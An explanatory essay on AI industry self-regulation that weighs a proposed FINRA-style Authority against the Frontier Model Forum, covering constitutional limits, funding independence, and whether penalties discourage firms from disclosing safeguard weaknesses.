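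Stan reported in September that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, how it would share that work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or what the rules for membership would be. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of assessments, but that the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. A developer could then come under standards that it had no part in writing. Cohere's chief executive has already accused the leading American firms of forming a "cartel", and said that the real dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

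Without government backing, the Authority would resemble FINRA much less than its founders suggest. No law would require a developer to join, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave. The founders could reduce this problem by signing contracts that bind them to future rulings and penalties, as credit traders do. However, competitors that punish one another take on antitrust risk.

Government backing would bring its own difficulties. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier finds the case for delegating power to private experts serious, but warns that audited self-regulation has recurring failure modes and faces constitutional barriers. FINRA met one of these barriers in 2024, when a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling a brokerage firm before the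 SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't hold that power unsupervised. An AI authority that could shut a developer out of the market would probably need an outside appeal as well.

The Council on Foreign Relations article gives a more radical answer to who should interpret the terms. Its three writers, two of them former officials responsible for AI at American agencies, would separate defining "safe" and "tested" from running the tests. Only money from outside the AI industry would fund the definitions, while industry money would pay for shared testing equipment. By that standard, neither the Forum nor the planned Authority should define the terms. FINRA's arrangement is less strict because industry funds it, although public governors must outnumber industry representatives on its board. The writers warn that even public members can come to favour other interests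 over time.

If the Authority opens with its reported tasks, it will probably become a more important interpreter than the Forum. An organisation that certifies auditors has to tell them what to check, and an auditor who must write "passed" or "failed" can't leave "sufficient" undefined for long. The Forum could still supply much of the vocabulary, because three of its founders would be running the new body. The Forum would also keep its information sharing and its research fund, and would be the only one of the two to include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors and journalists could then apply the Authority's meanings to those three companies' promises as well.

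This may not happen soon, or at all. The founders were still discussing candidates for chief executive in late September, and there appears to have been no launch by early December. According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

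### Whether penalties would make firms secretive

The best defence of a body without penalties is that firms will be more candid with it. If Northgate finds a serious hole in its safeguards, it can warn Eastbrook through the Forum without giving evidence to a body that could punish it. Eastbrook can then check its own model for the same hole. If the Forum could fine its members, Northgate's lawyers might advise it to say nothing, or not to look too hard for holes.

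There is some evidence for this. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that sharing information had helped its members make their models safer. In an issue brief that May, it called for clearer protections to encourage sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The brief described developers briefing officials, informally and by mutual agreement, on a new capability or on early results from red teaming. A company would be less willing to give such briefings if the officials could punish it for what they heard. The online commenter who could not see the agreement's text also thought that private channels might lead firms to share safety research they would not publish.

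Since 1976, for example, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to a NASA system. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use those reports to punish them, but it still writes binding rules, investigates with other evidence and can take away a pilot's licence. People can be frank with NASA because a different agency enforces the rules, and that enforcement also requires airlines to be safe.

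The value of frank disclosure also depends on how many of the disclosed weaknesses firms fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms find 100 serious weaknesses and fix only those they disclose. If they disclose 80 to a body without penalties and fix half of them, they fix 40. If they disclose only 50 to a body with penalties, but it makes them fix 90% of those, they fix 45. In this example, penalties lead to more repairs despite less disclosure. Other numbers could reverse the result, and nobody has published the figures that would settle the question for AI.

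The Frontier Model Forum separates voluntary sharing from incident reporting, so it could remain a confidential place for warnings while another body handled complaints. Confidentiality also doesn't justify leaving terms undefined. Northgate could publish what it means by "significant" and let an outside panel compare that meaning with the researcher's results, even if it needs privacy to admit a gap in its safeguards.
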